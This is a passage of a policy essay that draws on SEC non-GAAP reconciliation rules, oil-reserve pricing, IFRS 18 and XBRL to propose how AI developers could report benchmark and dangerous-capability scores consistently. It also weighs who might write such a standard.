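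The schedule also helps with comparisons over time. In the second quarter Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.555 billion, a GAAP margin of 8.4%, and its adjusted margin was 19%. Between the two quarters the GAAP margin fell by almost 12 points and the adjusted margin by only 4. An investor who saw only the adjusted figure would have missed a swing from profit to loss, though that figure may well be the better guide to how the core business is doing, since much of the difference comes from a program that matches employees' donations.

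The choice of GAAP figure matters too. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, more than its revenue, but Nolan explains that most of it was an accounting charge tied to the rising value of the company's convertible notes. A reconciliation to net loss would have made the two adjustments hard to see beside a much larger and mostly unrelated item. The SEC anticipated a problem like this when it changed "comparable" to "most directly comparable" in the final version of its rules. For a benchmark score, the most directly comparable figure would be the same model's score on the same benchmark under the common procedure, rather than an average over many benchmarks.

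### What SEC staff count as misleading

A company can publish an accurate reconciliation and still mislead people. SEC staff have therefore published questions and answers on how they read the rules, in the SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021). As of October 2025, the latest update was from December 2022, according to a law firm's guide, freewritings.law's *Non GAAP Financial Measures* (2025). The answers are interpretations and don't have the force of a rule, but companies that ignore them can expect a letter from the staff. Most of the answers have a close parallel in system cards.

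If a company leaves legal costs out of this year's profit but included similar costs in last year's, its profit will seem to have grown faster than it did. SEC staff consider that this could violate Regulation G unless the company discloses and explains the change. If the change is large enough, the company may also have to recalculate the earlier figures.

Anthropic made this kind of change on SWE-bench Verified when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning off and Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. The equivalent of recalculating would be to run Opus 4.5 again with reasoning on. Anthropic did something close to this when it published older models' scores on both versions of the Virology Capabilities Test.

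**Removing losses but not gains.** A company that excludes one-off costs from its profit but keeps a one-off gain from the same period could also be misleading investors. An AI developer can easily do the same with benchmark scores by accident. In a benchmark such as SWE-Bench Pro, some tests are too strict and others are too weak. A developer looking into its model's failures will find the strict tests, because they lower the model's score, but it has much less reason to examine the tasks its model passed.

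Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, but 20 of the failures should have been passes and 20 of the passes should have been failures. If the developer corrects only the mistaken failures, the score rises from 80% to 84%, whereas correcting both kinds of error leaves it at 80%.

With dangerous-capability tests, the developer gains from a low score, so the bias would be toward low scores. Anthropic fairly objects that its influence-campaign test used simulated people as targets. But simulated people could be harder or easier to influence than real ones, so the same objection should also count when the score is low.

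**Leaving out normal expenses.** Staff also object to measures that exclude the normal, recurring cash expenses of running the business, and they count an expense as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and at irregular intervals. The benchmark equivalent may be the effect of a model's safety filters. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench score for Fable 5 includes the trials in which a filter handed the task to an older model. A developer that dropped such trials as "technical interruptions" would be reporting on a product that its customers can't buy. The same applies to dropping runs that time out or crash, if this happens at every release.

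When GAAP requires a company to spread subscription revenue over the life of the subscription, the company can't report that revenue as earned on the day it bills the customer. SEC staff call a measure that does this "individually tailored". Unlike an ordinary adjustment, which removes an item, it changes the rule for recognizing one.

OpenAI's use of majority voting for o1 on the AIME mathematics competition is comparable. A student gives one answer per question, and most users read only one answer from a model. The majority-vote score is accurate, and interesting because it shows what the model can do with much more computation, but it measures something different from a single-answer score. The financial rule seems too strict for benchmarks in this respect, because researchers have good reasons to try new ways of using a model. Requiring the single-answer score next to the new one would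 be enough.

**Misleading labels.** In the SEC staff's view, a company violates Regulation G if it calls a figure "gross profit" but doesn't calculate it the way GAAP does. By that standard, a developer shouldn't label a score "SWE-bench Verified" if it comes from 477 of the 500 tasks, even with a footnote. "SWE-bench Verified (477 of 500 tasks)" would be acceptable. The model's label matters too, since Fable 5's Terminal-Bench score partly reflects the older model.

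Under Item 10(e), SEC staff consider a company's own measure unduly prominent if, for example, the company puts it in a headline before or without the GAAP figure, sets it in larger type than the GAAP figure, calls it a "record" without an equally prominent description of the GAAP result, or charts it without an equally prominent chart of the GAAP figure. A company that reports a ratio based on its own measure must also give the ratio based on GAAP.

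A reconciliation rule would change launch pages a lot. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra page would have to give common-protocol scores next to its FrontierMath and ExploitBench results, and any bar chart further down would need a second set of bars. A developer that advertised its score per dollar would also have to calculate that figure from the common-protocol score.

Finally, staff think some measures are so misleading that even detailed disclosure about every adjustment can't correct them. They give no example in that answer. For a system card, one might be a weapons-knowledge score from a model that refused most of the questions. The developer could report the number of refusals in a footnote, but readers still wouldn't know whether the model knew the answers, which is what matters if someone finds a way around the refusals. A schedule can't correct the score with arithmetic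 either, because the model never gave the missing answers, so the developer has to test a version that doesn't refuse.

A contaminated benchmark may belong in the same category. OpenAI could have kept publishing SWE-bench Verified scores with a warning, but it decided to stop.

### Working through a benchmark score

Suppose a developer can run 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified on its own computers. Its model solves 382 of those 477, and the developer reports a score of 382/477, or 80.1%.

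The simplest reconciliation deals only with the missing 23 tasks. The score over the full benchmark is 382/500 (76.4%) if they all count as failures and 405/500 (81.0%) if the model would have solved every one. The developer may have understated its result, but only if the model would have solved at least 19 of the 23. Narrowing the range would require running the tasks.

Under SEC rules, when a company forecasts a non-GAAP measure and can't work out the matching GAAP forecast without unreasonable effort, it can leave out that part of the reconciliation, but it must identify the missing information and disclose its probable significance. An AI developer could already do the same for a benchmark, at no extra expense, by naming the 23 tasks, explaining why they wouldn't run, and printing the range from 76.4% to 81.0%.

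Suppose the developer fixes the technical problem, runs the 23 tasks and solves 12 of them. Suppose it had also used its own harness and let the model attempt each task four times, with a scoring model picking one answer to submit. The common procedure calls for a standard harness, one attempt per task and all 500 tasks. The schedule might look like this, starting from the standard figure as SEC staff require.

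| Step | Tasks solved | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-protocol score | 350 of 500 | 70.0% | |
| Use the developer's harness | 380 of 500 | 76.0% | +6.0 |
| Pick one answer from four attempts | 394 of 500 | 78.8% | +2.8 |
| Leave out 23 tasks | 382 of 477 | 80.1% | +1.3 |

The missing tasks account for the smallest part of the ten-point gap, although they look the most suspicious. The harness accounts for more than half. A customer who plans to use the developer's own coding tool can reasonably take 76.0% as the relevant score, while 70.0% is more relevant to one who plans to use the model in another company's tool.

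However, the size of each step depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the model would solve 375 tasks with the standard harness and four attempts. If the schedule added the attempts first, they would account for 5.0 points instead of 2.8, and the change of harness would account for 3.8 instead of 6.0.

| | One attempt | One answer picked from four |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 70.0% | 75.0% |
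| Developer's harness | 76.0% | 78.8% |

The total is 8.8 points in either order, but the split changes because the two adjustments fix some of the same failures. Some tasks fail because the model makes a careless mistake that either a better harness or another try will fix, and those tasks count toward whichever adjustment comes first.

Financial reconciliations don't have this problem. Anthropic's stock-based pay was $1.07 billion whether or not the company also removed its donations, because both amounts were already in its accounts and neither affects the other. An accountant can add or subtract them in any order. In a benchmark reconciliation, each intermediate score generally needs its own run. The 76.0% in the schedule, for example, exists only if someone has run the model with the developer's harness and a single attempt.

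The order also gives developers a new way to mislead readers. A company that wanted to play down its reliance on repeated attempts would put them last. One fair solution is to average over the possible orders, which in this case gives 4.9 points for the harness and 3.9 for the attempts. But this requires a score for every combination of choices, which means four scores for two choices and 32 for five. The average is also hard to explain to anyone who wants to know what the harness did.

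A fixed order for everyone seems better. Putting the harness before the attempts requires fewer new runs. A developer that makes four attempts at each task already has the single-attempt results in its records, and it can average the four if it made the attempts independently. It would then need only one new set of runs, with the standard harness and one attempt at each task. Starting with the attempts would mean making four attempts at every task with the standard harness as well, at roughly four times the cost. Leaving out the 23 tasks can come last, since it takes only arithmetic once the developer has run all 500.

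Each step also has a margin of error. If the developer's harness solved 45 tasks that the standard harness failed, and failed 15 that the standard harness solved, its net gain would be the 30 tasks in the schedule, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The true effect of the harness could plausibly be from 3 to 9 points. Unlike a company's reconciliation, which has to be exact to the dollar, a developer's should include the uncertainty for each step, or readers will take small steps more seriously than they deserve.

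Anthropic has already published most of what a real reconciliation schedule would need. On 489 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% with the plain method and 70.3% with extra attempts. Counting the 11 missing tasks as failures lowers the first score to 62.3%. The schedule would start at 62.3%, add 1.4 points for excluding the missing tasks, and add 6.6 for making extra attempts and selecting among them. It would still lack a step for the harness, which is probably the hardest figure to get.

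For dangerous-capability tests, the developer's own choices may make the score lower than the common-protocol figure. The schedule would then run downward from the common-protocol figure to the developer's score, with steps for safeguards left on, a time limit, or a limit of one attempt. The same equal-prominence requirement would put the higher, more worrying score in the card's summary. The developer would also need to give a specific reason for each choice. In one comment letter, quoted in Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics*, the SEC told a company that wanting to give investors additional data did not sufficiently justify a non-GAAP measure. Similarly, it would not be enough for a developer to say that it used its standard internal settings.

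### Did the rules improve company reporting?

Academic evidence suggests that the rules helped somewhat. *The Impact of the SEC's Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures* (Heflin and Hsu, 2008) compared companies' adjusted earnings before and after the rules. Companies became modestly less likely to exclude costs, the exclusions got smaller, and adjusted earnings were less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. The rules may not have caused all of this, because they arrived at the same time as the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and soon after some famous frauds, when many executives had other reasons to be careful.

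*SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, 2008) judged the quality of companies' exclusions from adjusted earnings by testing whether the excluded costs predicted later performance. A truly one-off cost shouldn't, so if excluded costs keep showing up in future results, the company was probably hiding an ordinary expense. By this measure, exclusions improved after the SEC intervened. As one would hope, the companies that stopped reporting adjusted earnings altogether had been making worse exclusions beforehand.

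But they also found that exclusions of "special items" got worse. These are things like restructuring charges, which investors generally accept as reasonable to exclude. After the SEC's intervention, these items became more likely to recur, which suggests that some managers had moved ordinary expenses into this category. Similarly, if a reconciliation rule treated "infrastructure failures" as a routine adjustment, I would expect developers to put some of the model's own failures in that category.

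Elliott (2006), *Are Investors Influenced by Pro Forma Emphasis and Reconciliations in Earnings Announcements?*, tested the effect of prominence in an experiment. ("Pro forma" was then the usual name for adjusted earnings.) Elliott varied whether an earnings announcement emphasized the adjusted or the GAAP figure, and whether it included a reconciliation. Emphasis swayed nonprofessional investors, but the mere presence of an adjusted figure did not. A side-by-side reconciliation weakened the effect of emphasis. Professional analysts, by contrast, tended to trust the adjusted figure more when it came with a reconciliation.

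Both results matter for system cards. A customer skimming a launch page is roughly like the nonprofessional investor, so where a developer puts the common-protocol score could matter as much as whether it publishes the score. An expert reader may give a developer more credit for publishing a schedule, which is a problem if nobody has checked its numbers.

By 2016 companies were using adjusted figures more often and more prominently, and the gaps between those figures and the GAAP figures had grown. SEC staff responded with new guidance that year and again in 2022, according to Deloitte. Since then staff have sent companies fewer comments about prominence, and disclosures have improved, but non-GAAP measures are still among the most frequent subjects of SEC comments. Some comment letters address very basic points, such as one telling a company to discuss its net loss before its adjusted profit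 and another telling a company to start its reconciliation from the GAAP figure.

So the general duty to reconcile, which had existed since 2003, also needed detailed examples and a staff that reads filings and writes back. Even with both, companies don't always understand why staff found a measure potentially misleading, an SEC official told a conference in December 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC officials we are not done talking about non-GAAP measures*. A rule for benchmark scores would probably need similar continuing guidance, and more often, because the tests change faster than accounting does.

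### What the extra runs would cost

The SEC expected its rule to take little work. It estimated that a junior accountant would need half an hour for each reconciliation and that a typical company would prepare about six a year, for a total of 42,000 hours a year across some 14,000 companies. The estimate may be optimistic, but the work is mostly arithmetic on figures the company already has.

A benchmark reconciliation costs more because the developer has to run the model again. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort costs an average of $26.54 a task on Artificial Analysis' index. At that price, one attempt at each of 500 tasks would cost about $13,300, and five attempts at each would cost about $66,000. Five attempts at every task in thirty benchmarks of that size would cost around $2 million. These figures are rough because coding tasks may cost more or less than the index's average, and a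 developer pays less than the list price for its own model.

Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. The extra runs would have added $2 million, or about 0.02%. That is a lot of money for a university or a small company, so a rule could exempt small developers, or apply only to the scores that a developer puts on its launch page or uses to decide whether a model is dangerous.

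Large developers might not need to run extra trials. Anthropic, for example, could have split its 25 trials of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified across five setups, with five trials each. The headline score would have been almost as precise, and readers would have had a nearly complete reconciliation.

Time and labor are more serious constraints. Engineers have to get a standard harness working with each new model, often in the last weeks before a launch, and a model trained to use one set of tools may fail with another for trivial reasons. If the developer puts little effort into the standard harness, the common-protocol score will be too low and the step for its own harness will look too large. Both errors would make the developer's own tools look better, so it has little incentive to fix them. A sensible rule would let developers publish the schedule a few weeks after launch, provided they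 publish the range for any missing steps in the meantime.

Tests that involve people are harder to repeat. Rerunning a study like Anthropic's biology trial with expert teams, first with another harness and then with a different time limit, would use up scarce experts, and anyone who repeated the tasks would have learned from the first attempt. A full reconciliation of these studies would be an unreasonable effort in the SEC's sense, but the developer could still list the choices that might have changed the result and estimate the direction and size of each effect.

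## What can serve as the standard measure when AI has no GAAP?

A reconciliation schedule for a benchmark has to start from a score produced under a common protocol, and most benchmarks have no such score. A developer required to reconcile its 80.1% might have nothing to reconcile it to. Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis run many models the same way, but they choose their own tests, and developers have no duty to publish the results.

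Finance sometimes lacks a good standard measure too. GAAP has no rule for counting an app's monthly users, and net income is a poor measure of performance for a company that owns office buildings. Regulators and standard-setters have filled such gaps in several ways, four of which could work for AI with some changes.

### OpenAI's two revenue figures

News outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as about $70 billion in September 2026 and about $50 billion in October. Annualized revenue is a company's sales over a recent period, scaled up to a full year, and GAAP doesn't define it. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) attributes the gap to how sales through cloud companies are counted. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Anthropic's AI service, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and counts the cloud company's cut as an expense.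 OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills's sources described the $70 billion figure as an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method.

Both methods comply with GAAP. The right one depends on whether the company is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the service and has to deliver it, or an agent for someone else. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna points out that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. So even GAAP doesn't guarantee comparable revenue figures, but it narrows the disagreement to one known judgment, which a reader can adjust for if the company publishes the amounts.

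Without those amounts, it is hard to tell where the $70 billion came from. If including the partners' share raised OpenAI's figure from $50 billion to $70 billion, partners would be keeping $20 billion a year, or 29% of the larger figure. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that excluding the partners' share would cut Anthropic's revenue by only 6–10%. OpenAI may sell more through partners, or let them keep more of each sale. But *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the $70 billion was one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's chief financial officer said that annualized revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

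Earlier reports had put the figure at just over $40 billion in mid-August. Multiplying $40 billion by 1.7 gives $68 billion, so the investor may have applied the growth rate to the wrong month. (If the September figure was $50 billion, the June figure was about $29 billion.) The August figure itself reportedly included income from Microsoft's sales that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

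The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results* (2020) covers numbers like this as key performance indicators, which are operating metrics that a company defines for itself. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020), a company should first check whether other rules already cover the metric, such as Regulation G for non-GAAP measures. Beyond that, Faegre Drinker's *MD&A's Makeover Part II* explains that the SEC generally expects the company to define the metric clearly and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors, and how management uses it. If the company changes its method, it should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affects current and earlier figures. The guidance would bind OpenAI only if it files reports with the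 SEC, but a two-line definition of "annualized revenue" would have prevented most of the confusion.

A developer could provide the same information for every benchmark in its next system card, without waiting for an agreed standard. The most useful item might be how management uses the metric. A score from a test first run a week before launch means something different from a score that engineers spent months using to choose between training runs. Developers rarely tell readers which happened. KPI disclosure is limited, however, because two developers could each define their method perfectly and still publish scores that nobody can compare.

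SEC staff might object even to some figures meant to help investors compare companies. According to the staff answers in the SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, a company may mislead investors if it presents gross revenue when GAAP requires net. If GAAP requires OpenAI to report net revenue, a grossed-up figure like the $70 billion could therefore be misleading, even though investors had a sensible reason to want it. A benchmark rule should be more lenient. If a developer reruns its model with a rival's harness so that readers can compare the two models, it should be free to publish the result under a clear label.

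### A definition from the property industry

Under GAAP, a company that owns buildings must record depreciation, an annual expense for their wear and age. But a well-kept office block may hold its value for decades, so net income can make a healthy landlord look unprofitable. Nareit, the trade association for real estate investment trusts, therefore defined funds from operations (FFO). In simplified form, FFO is net income plus depreciation on real estate, excluding gains and losses from selling property. A trust with net income of $20 million, $50 million of depreciation on its buildings and a $10 million gain from selling a building would have FFO of $60 million.

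SEC staff accept Nareit's definition of funds from operations as it stood on May 17, 2016, so Nareit can't change what they accept by rewriting it. Companies can report the measure per share. They can also present their own adjusted versions if they follow the other non-GAAP rules.

Benchmark maintainers could do the same job by publishing a numbered protocol that fixes the tasks, harness, budget, number of attempts and scoring rule. A regulator or a large customer could then accept, say, version 3 of that protocol, and developers would print the version number next to the score. Maintainers already number their task sets, as with Terminal-Bench 4.0, so they would only need to extend the numbering to the rest of the procedure. Developers could still publish an adjusted score beside the standard one.

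FFO had the advantage of starting from net income, which auditors had already checked. A benchmark protocol would have no audited figure to start from. FFO also usually makes Nareit's members look better, since adding back depreciation raises the figure. This does little harm when an investor compares one trust with another, because both benefit from the same adjustment. A generous protocol for coding scores would be similarly harmless in a ranking. But readers compare a dangerous-capability score with a threshold as well as with other models' scores. If developers agreed on a protocol that made danger hard to detect, the scores would still be comparable, but every model would look safe.

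### A prescribed price for oil

How much oil a company can profitably extract depends on the price of oil, so an optimistic company could inflate its reserve estimate by assuming a high price. The SEC prevents this by prescribing the price in Rule 4-10 of Regulation S-X. A company estimating its proved reserves must use the average of the prices on the first day of each month over the past 12 months, unless a contract sets the price. At the end of 2008, the SEC adopted this average to replace the price on the last day of the year, because a single day's price could be unrepresentative.

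Every company has to estimate its proved reserves using the past year's average price, so none can choose the price that suits it. Hardly anyone would choose that average as the best forecast of future prices, and it can produce strange results. ExxonMobil removed all 3.5 billion barrels at its Kearl oil-sands project in Canada from its proved reserves for 2016 because that year's prices were so low, even though the oil was still in the ground. The SEC also lets a company add a table showing its reserves at other prices, including management's own forecast, as long as it discloses the assumptions.

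The closest equivalent to GAAP for a benchmark is a common harness with a fixed budget for each task. Suppose two developers publish the following results for the same benchmark and harness.

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 58% | 64% |
| $5 (standard case) | 70% | 71% |
| $25 | 82% | 75% |

If each developer could choose the budget, A's developer would advertise the result at $25, B's would advertise the result at $1, and each would claim a lead of six or seven points. The standard case shows that the models perform about equally at a moderate price, and the other rows help customers who want to spend less or more. A customer with millions of simple jobs should probably choose B, and one with a few difficult problems should choose A.

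Setting the budget is harder than averaging oil prices. Developers set their own prices, so one could offer a temporary discount around the test date. A token limit would avoid this, but models divide text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. For customers, a budget in dollars at the public list price seems better, with the token count reported alongside. For dangerous capabilities, the standard budget should be much higher, because a determined attacker might spend thousands of dollars on a single problem. The developer's best attempt should also count if it scores higher than the standard protocol.

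Oil disclosure rules also offer a way to handle uncertainty. If a company estimates proved reserves with probabilities, it must have at least a 90% chance of recovering the stated amount or more. Under a similar rule, an AI developer whose model scored 80% on 500 tasks, with a standard error of 1.8 points, would report a headline score of about 77.7%. On a dangerous-capability test, the cautious figure is the upper one, about 82.3%.

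### Bringing a company's own measures into the accounts

IFRS 18, which the International Accounting Standards Board issued in April 2024, will require companies that use international accounting standards to explain their "management-defined performance measures" inside their financial statements. These measures are subtotals of income and expenses, such as adjusted operating profit, that a company uses in public communications to give management's view of its performance. The standard applies to financial years that start on or after January 1, 2027.

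For each adjusted measure, the company must explain in a single note why it considers the measure useful, how it calculates it, and what has changed since the previous year. The note must also reconcile the measure to the nearest standard figure. The note is part of the financial statements, so the auditor must examine it. In the US, Item 10(e) generally forbids companies to put non-GAAP measures in the notes to their financial statements, which keeps adjusted figures from being mixed with the official ones but leaves them unaudited.

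The international approach looks more promising for system cards, because developers' preferred scores will dominate launch pages whatever the rules are. A developer could list every score from its launch page in one section of the card, with the same explanation and reconciliation, and whoever reviews the card would have to check them. An auditor could confirm that the developer calculated a score as described, but not that the benchmark is a good test of coding or virology.

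IFRS 18 also leaves some gaps that an AI rule shouldn't copy. It doesn't treat social media posts as public communications, though developers announce many scores on social media. It doesn't cover revenue on its own or user numbers, so it wouldn't have helped with OpenAI's $70 billion. Because the duty depends on public use, a company can avoid it by keeping a figure private. An AI rule with the same limit wouldn't cover the many benchmark results that Anthropic shared with METR but left out of its public card.

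### A common format for results

Even with a standard measure, someone who wants to compare twenty models has to find twenty sets of numbers. The SEC dealt with this problem in financial statements by requiring companies, in stages from 2009, to label the figures in XBRL, a format that computers can read. Each figure carries a tag from a public list, the company's name, the period and the unit. A program can then collect every listed company's revenue for a given year without anyone retyping it.

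AI researchers have built something similar. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public database of about 230,000 results. Each record lists who produced the result, the model tested, the settings used and how to interpret the score. Contributors can't quietly delete or overwrite a record, and when two results conflict, both stay visible.

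Evaluation Cards, the project behind Reuel and colleagues' findings on missing settings, combines this database with information about the benchmarks and traces each score to its exact source. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, in Artificial Analysis' collection.

| | XBRL | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
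| Who has to use it | Companies that file financial statements with the SEC | Nobody |
| Missing information | Companies must tag every figure in the statements | Contributors can leave fields blank |
| What a label refers to | Usually a GAAP definition | A benchmark, in whatever setup the tester used |

Allowing blanks makes sense for a volunteer project, since a stricter one would get fewer contributions, but it produces thin records. IBM Research reports that model providers disclosed temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, less than 25% of the time. In Evaluation Cards, the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation the project looks for. If a rule required developers to publish their system-card scores in this format and give a reason for every blank, readers could at least see what each developer had chosen to leave out.

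The format can't make the scores comparable. Results for nominally the same test can differ by as much as 20 points, according to IBM Research. Researchers at Hugging Face traced conflicting scores for the same Llama model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to different harnesses. Complete records would have shown them the cause much sooner, but they would still have had two scores. XBRL has a milder version of this problem, because a company can create its own tag when no standard one fits, and a program can't easily match one company's custom tag with another's.

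There is some evidence, though, that a common protocol would work. Every Eval Ever reran tasks from HELM, an established leaderboard with a published method, and its results mostly matched the official ones. Where they didn't, it found specific defects in the procedure. Tests in which a model works for hours with software tools will be harder to reproduce, and the project covers them less well.

### When should a benchmark retire?

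Revenue will still be a sensible measure in twenty years, but a benchmark may last only months. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain this with a simple model. They treat a task's power to tell leading models apart as

discriminating power = φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure).

Here φ is a function that peaks when a task's difficulty equals the ability of the best models. Exposure runs from 0 for a fresh task to 1 for a task that models or their developers have learned to anticipate completely. A task therefore loses value if models become too good for it or if its contents leak.

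Suppose every leading model solves the same 430 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, and none solves another 40. Only the remaining 30 tasks can separate the models. A model that solves 20 of those scores 90%, and one that solves 15 scores 89%, so a few lucky answers could reverse their order.

Esposito and Zhang also argue that replacement tasks get more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write them. A private company that builds a benchmark pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it invests too little. These conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions, so the model is weak evidence by itself. But it fits the history of SWE-bench Verified and its replacement, since OpenAI stopped recommending both within about two years.

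A standard should therefore specify in advance when to retire a benchmark. That could be when the gaps between leading models become smaller than the margin of error, when an audit finds that more than a set share of tasks is broken, or when models can reproduce the tasks from memory. Before retiring a benchmark, developers should run the old and new tests on the same models at least once, so that readers can link the two series of scores. Evaluation Cards has a field for marking a benchmark as deprecated or superseded, but filling it in is voluntary.

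Without fixed conditions for retiring a test, a developer could declare it outdated just as its results became embarrassing. This matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities. When every model reaches the top of a coding test, readers lose only a way of ranking them, but a weapons test that a model has topped can no longer rule out a serious danger. If the developer then retires the weapons test without replacing it, the card will look cleaner just when readers have more reason to worry.

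### Who would write the standard?

GAAP grew out of private practice. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) recounts that after the crash of 1929, accountants began to standardize methods businesses already used, and Congress left the details of its new reporting rules to them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) did not take over the job until 1973. O'Reilly's AI Disclosures Project set out to encourage something similar for AI, but acknowledges that it made little progress at first because a standard language for such a new technology was hard to find.

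Developers could write the standard together. They know the most about how their models behave and already have the computers to run the tests. But they would share an interest in lenient danger tests, and an agreement among competitors could raise antitrust problems.

A government institute wouldn't have that interest. The obvious candidate in the US is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it lacks the stability a standard needs. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had replaced its original choice for the job because of past work for Anthropic, and that CAISI was thought to have lost influence in fights over AI policy.

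Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a third option that month in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by brokerage firms, that regulates them under the SEC's supervision. The new body would develop tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other fields. Industry would probably provide most of its money, and independent experts would sit on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US.

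Hassabis would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, and replace saturated ones. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them from developers, so that nobody could train a model on them.

The idea quickly gained support. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering a similar plan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) reported that the pact the White House announced on September 29 left the companies to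 police themselves.

Critics have focused on the risk of capture, in which the body ends up serving the companies it regulates. FINRA's record gives them some grounds. Kahn cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA didn't apply its new "restricted" label to any high-risk brokerage in the first year, although the firm identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear path from voluntary to mandatory testing, and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the way companies paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that only neutral, non-industry money fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while developers pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through the engineering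 consortium MLCommons.

This separation matches how finance works better than the FINRA model does. FINRA supervises brokers, while FASB writes accounting standards. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, public companies have had to pay a fee that funds FASB, so a company can't punish it for an unwelcome rule by withholding a donation. A similar fee on AI developers might be more realistic than finding enough money from neutral sources. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests another version, a charge on companies that supply computing power. It would also give independent members a two- or three-seat majority on the board, much like FINRA's current 12 to 10.

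A standard-setter with independent funding and a sound board can still face political pressure. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense. Companies lobbied against the plan, the Senate voted 88 to 9 to condemn it, and FASB settled for disclosure in the notes. It didn't require the expense until 2004. An AI standard-setter that proposed a rule making danger scores look worse could face similar opposition, backed by more money.

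Gaming would be a bigger problem than in accounting. FASB can publish every rule because companies can't make sales just by knowing how to record them, but a developer that knows a benchmark's questions can get its model to answer them correctly. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend publishing the procedures and protecting the questions. But secrecy can hide errors. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because its engineers could read them, and a secret test could contain just as many errors without anyone outside noticing. Independent reviewers should see the questions while the test is in use. The standard-setter could publish most questions after the test is retired, though those about weapons would have to stay secret.

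Accounting standards also change too slowly for AI. Companies had more than two and a half years to prepare for IFRS 18, while Anthropic released successive models ten weeks apart. Thomas warns that a self-regulatory body has little reason to keep updating its rules once it has met its legal minimum. He would let the government supervisor set a deadline and write the rule itself if the body failed to act. Oil reporting has a simpler safeguard, because the SEC wrote the price formula once and the price changes every year without a new rule. A benchmark standard could likewise fix the conditions for retiring a test and a formula for the standard budget, while letting the list of tests change every quarter.

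## How do rules on investment performance deal with missing baselines?

Even a score produced under an agreed protocol means little without something to compare it with. Investment returns have the same problem. A 12% gain is excellent in a year when the market fell and poor in a year when it rose 25%. Without rules, fund managers would mention the market only when they had beaten it, so US regulators specify several comparisons that they must report.

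### Standard periods and a broad index

A mutual fund pools investors' money to buy shares or bonds. If a fund advertises its performance, SEC Rule 482 requires it to show returns over one, five and ten years. According to FINRA's *Notice To Members 91-79*, this requirement replaced earlier guidelines that only recommended which periods to show. The rule also specifies how funds must calculate the returns.

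Suppose a fund gained 30% last year but averaged only 5% a year over the past decade. Its manager would like to advertise the 30%. An investor who put in $10,000 ten years ago now has about $16,300, but would have about $23,700 if the fund had matched a market that returned 9% a year. Readers can tell from the ten-year figure that the fund did poorly only if they also know the market's return.

Funds must show their returns beside those of a market index in their annual reports to shareholders. The SEC's *Tailored Shareholder Reports Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that the index must represent the overall stock or bond market in which the fund invests. A healthcare fund can't meet the requirement with an index of healthcare companies, and indexes limited to "growth" or "value" shares don't qualify either. The requirement is somewhat flexible, so a fund that invests in Asia, for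 example, may be able to use an index of Asian markets. These requirements apply to reports sent since July 24, 2024.

Someone deciding between a healthcare fund and a cheap index fund needs to know how the broad market did. A broad index can be a crude measure of the manager's skill, because the manager might choose companies well in a year when the whole sector falls. The fund can add a healthcare index to show that skill.

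### Returns before and after fees

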